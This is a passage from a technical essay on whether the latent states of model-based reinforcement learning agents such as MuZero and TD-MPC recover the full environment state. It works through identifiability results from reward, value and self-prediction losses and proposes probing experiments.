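Regression on the costs gives $N$, and factoring $N$ gives $M$. If the true state is $(h_1 + h_2,\, h_2)$, the squared length is $h_1^2 + 2h_1h_2 + 2h_2^2$, so

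$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 2, so a single target is enough to recover a two-dimensional state. This requires every direction of the state to affect the cost eventually, so the colour of the corridor's wall would still be missing. The result also depends on the encoder being linear, because a deep network could calculate the summed cost itself and store only that.

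The costs determine the state only up to a rotation or reflection, since these leave lengths unchanged, so unrolled latents may not match encoded ones. If the encoder represents a state as (3, 4), the dynamics network could represent it as (5, 0) and predict the same cost of 25. Tian and colleagues found that predicting one step ahead may not make the two agree, and they fit a matrix to align them. They say that MuZero avoids the problem by predicting several steps. In de Vries and colleagues' MountainCar agents, three steps weren't enough, perhaps because a nonlinear dynamics network can work with both versions. Fitting a similar map from unrolled to encoded latents before decoding would be an easy way to check whether MuZero's unrolled latents have lost a variable or only represent it differently.

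Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, asked when an agent's values determine how the environment moves. For a goal $g$ with reward $r_g$ and values $V_g$, the value of an action is

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\right]$$

If the values and rewards are known, the unknowns are the transition probabilities $P$, and each goal gives one equation per state and action.

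In the corridor, under the policy "always right", the bracket equals 0.729, 0.81, 0.90 and 1 for moves into cells 1 to 4. Because these numbers all differ, an action worth 0.81 can lead only to cell 2 if the environment is deterministic. But if transitions may be random, 0.81 could also come from a 53% chance of cell 1 and a 47% chance of cell 3, and it takes more goals to rule this out. Letcher and colleagues prove that almost any single reward function is enough to determine where actions lead in a finite deterministic environment, while a random environment requires goals that span the whole state space. Exceptions in the deterministic case include mazes in which two cells are equally far from the goal, since both cells give the same number. A red wall and a blue wall also give the same numbers, so the colour can't be recovered.

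Their experiments needed few goals. In a gridworld of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly when the world was deterministic, four were enough with wind, and 20 with random teleporting. For a simulated arm called Reacher, they trained an agent on four position goals and extracted a model from its values. Policies trained only inside that model could reach target velocities almost optimally, although none of the original agent's rewards had depended on velocity. This is good evidence that values can contain information about the dynamics that the rewards don't.

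The result from Letcher and colleagues is not yet evidence about latents, because they extract the model from the agent's values over many known states, whereas a decoder for MuZero takes one latent at a time. An agent can have a different value for every state even if each latent contains only that state's value.

### When self-prediction determines the state

In the default TD-MPC2, the consistency loss has a target of 512 numbers, far more than the single number in a reward. But the encoder produces that target, so if the latents collapsed, the target's rank would be zero.

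Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, sort encoders by what they must preserve:

| Kind of encoder | Observations can share a latent only if they agree on | Wall colour |
|---|---|---|
| Value-preserving | the best achievable value of every action | may be absent |
| Self-predictive | expected rewards and the distribution of next latents | may be absent |
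| Observation-predictive | expected rewards and the distribution of next observations | must be present |

Every observation-predictive encoder is also self-predictive, and every self-predictive encoder preserves values, but the reverse doesn't hold. Ni and colleagues class TD-MPC and EfficientZero as self-predictive. They list MuZero's class as unknown because MuZero learns values and rewards but has no loss on the next latent. These labels describe ideal encoders, which a trained network may fall short of.

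Suppose an agent walks ten steps to a junction, and an arrow that stays in view shows which way to turn there. Until the junction, the best action is to walk on, and the best value is the same for both arrows. MuZero unrolls five steps in training, so the arrow affects its policy target only within five steps of the junction. Further back, no target depends on the arrow. In TD-MPC, the latent at the junction must contain the arrow, so the latent one step earlier must help to predict it, and so on back to the start. A probe for the arrow eight steps before the junction should therefore succeed in TD-MPC but could fail in MuZero.

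Ni and colleagues also prove that a self-predicting latent with exact best values determines the expected reward, which equals the value of an action minus the discounted value of what follows. In the corridor, moving right from cell 2 is worth 0.9 and leads to a cell worth 1, so the reward is $0.9 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. In this ideal case, TD-MPC's reward loss adds no information to the latent.

Ni and colleagues prove that when a linear encoder is trained only on self-prediction, blocking gradients through the target preserves the number of independent directions the encoder started with. This explains how the latent stays varied, but it doesn't establish whether those directions encode the state. In their experiments on 20 small gridworld tasks, the number of directions was preserved when a slow-moving copy of the encoder computed the target, as in TD-MPC, but fell when the current encoder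 computed it with gradients blocked, as in TD-MPC2. The agents in these experiments didn't use TD-MPC2's SimNorm, so TD-MPC2's latents may behave differently.

To recover the full state from self-prediction, the existing proofs add a condition on the latents. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) shows that making them follow a Gaussian distribution can identify the state up to a linear map. LeWM's SIGReg term is meant to do this. The proof leaves open how the state responds to actions. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) includes actions and gives conditions under which the best encoder satisfies

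$$h(o_t) = W s_t, \qquad W^\top W = I$$

The latent is then a rotated or reflected copy of the true state $s_t$, and a linear probe would recover every variable. This result requires each true direction to be more predictable than any nonlinear alternative, and the actions to vary among visits to the same state. A skilled agent that nearly always takes the same action in a given state provides little such variation. TD-MPC2 also doesn't meet the Gaussian condition, because SimNorm makes its latents positive and fixes their sums.

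A variable that a probe recovers may still be irrelevant to the task. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, a model trained without explicit tasks assigns too many variables to each task, never too few. The proofs apply to perfectly trained models, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call for closing the gap between identifiability theory and algorithms that work in practice.

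### What a decoder should recover

Together, the losses and these results suggest what a post-hoc decoder should find in each agent:

| Feature of the observation | MuZero | TD-MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reward or value within the unrolled steps | present | present |
| Leaves the value equal but changes the best action | present | present |
| Matters only beyond the unrolled steps | may be missing | present |
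| Predictable but never matters | may be missing | may be missing, but more likely to survive |
| Random and never matters | no loss preserves it | no loss preserves it |

These predictions apply to well-trained agents and ignore any information retained from the untrained encoder. A relevant feature may also be missing from the latent if it contributes too little to the loss. This may be why Vakalis's probes failed to find the hidden coefficient mentioned earlier, since encoding it could have reduced the model's prediction error by only about 0.3%.

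Vakalis's images could be used to test this directly. Suppose the reward is $L_1 + L_2$, and at each step $L_1$ shrinks to 90% of its value and $L_2$ to 50%. The next reward is then $0.9L_1 + 0.5L_2$, which is not a multiple of the first. If one scalar reward puts only one variable into the latent whatever the training horizon, probes of a MuZero agent should recover only the sum. If unrolling adds constraints, as the car example suggests, the probes should recover $L_1$ and $L_2$ separately, but not the two variables that never affect the reward.
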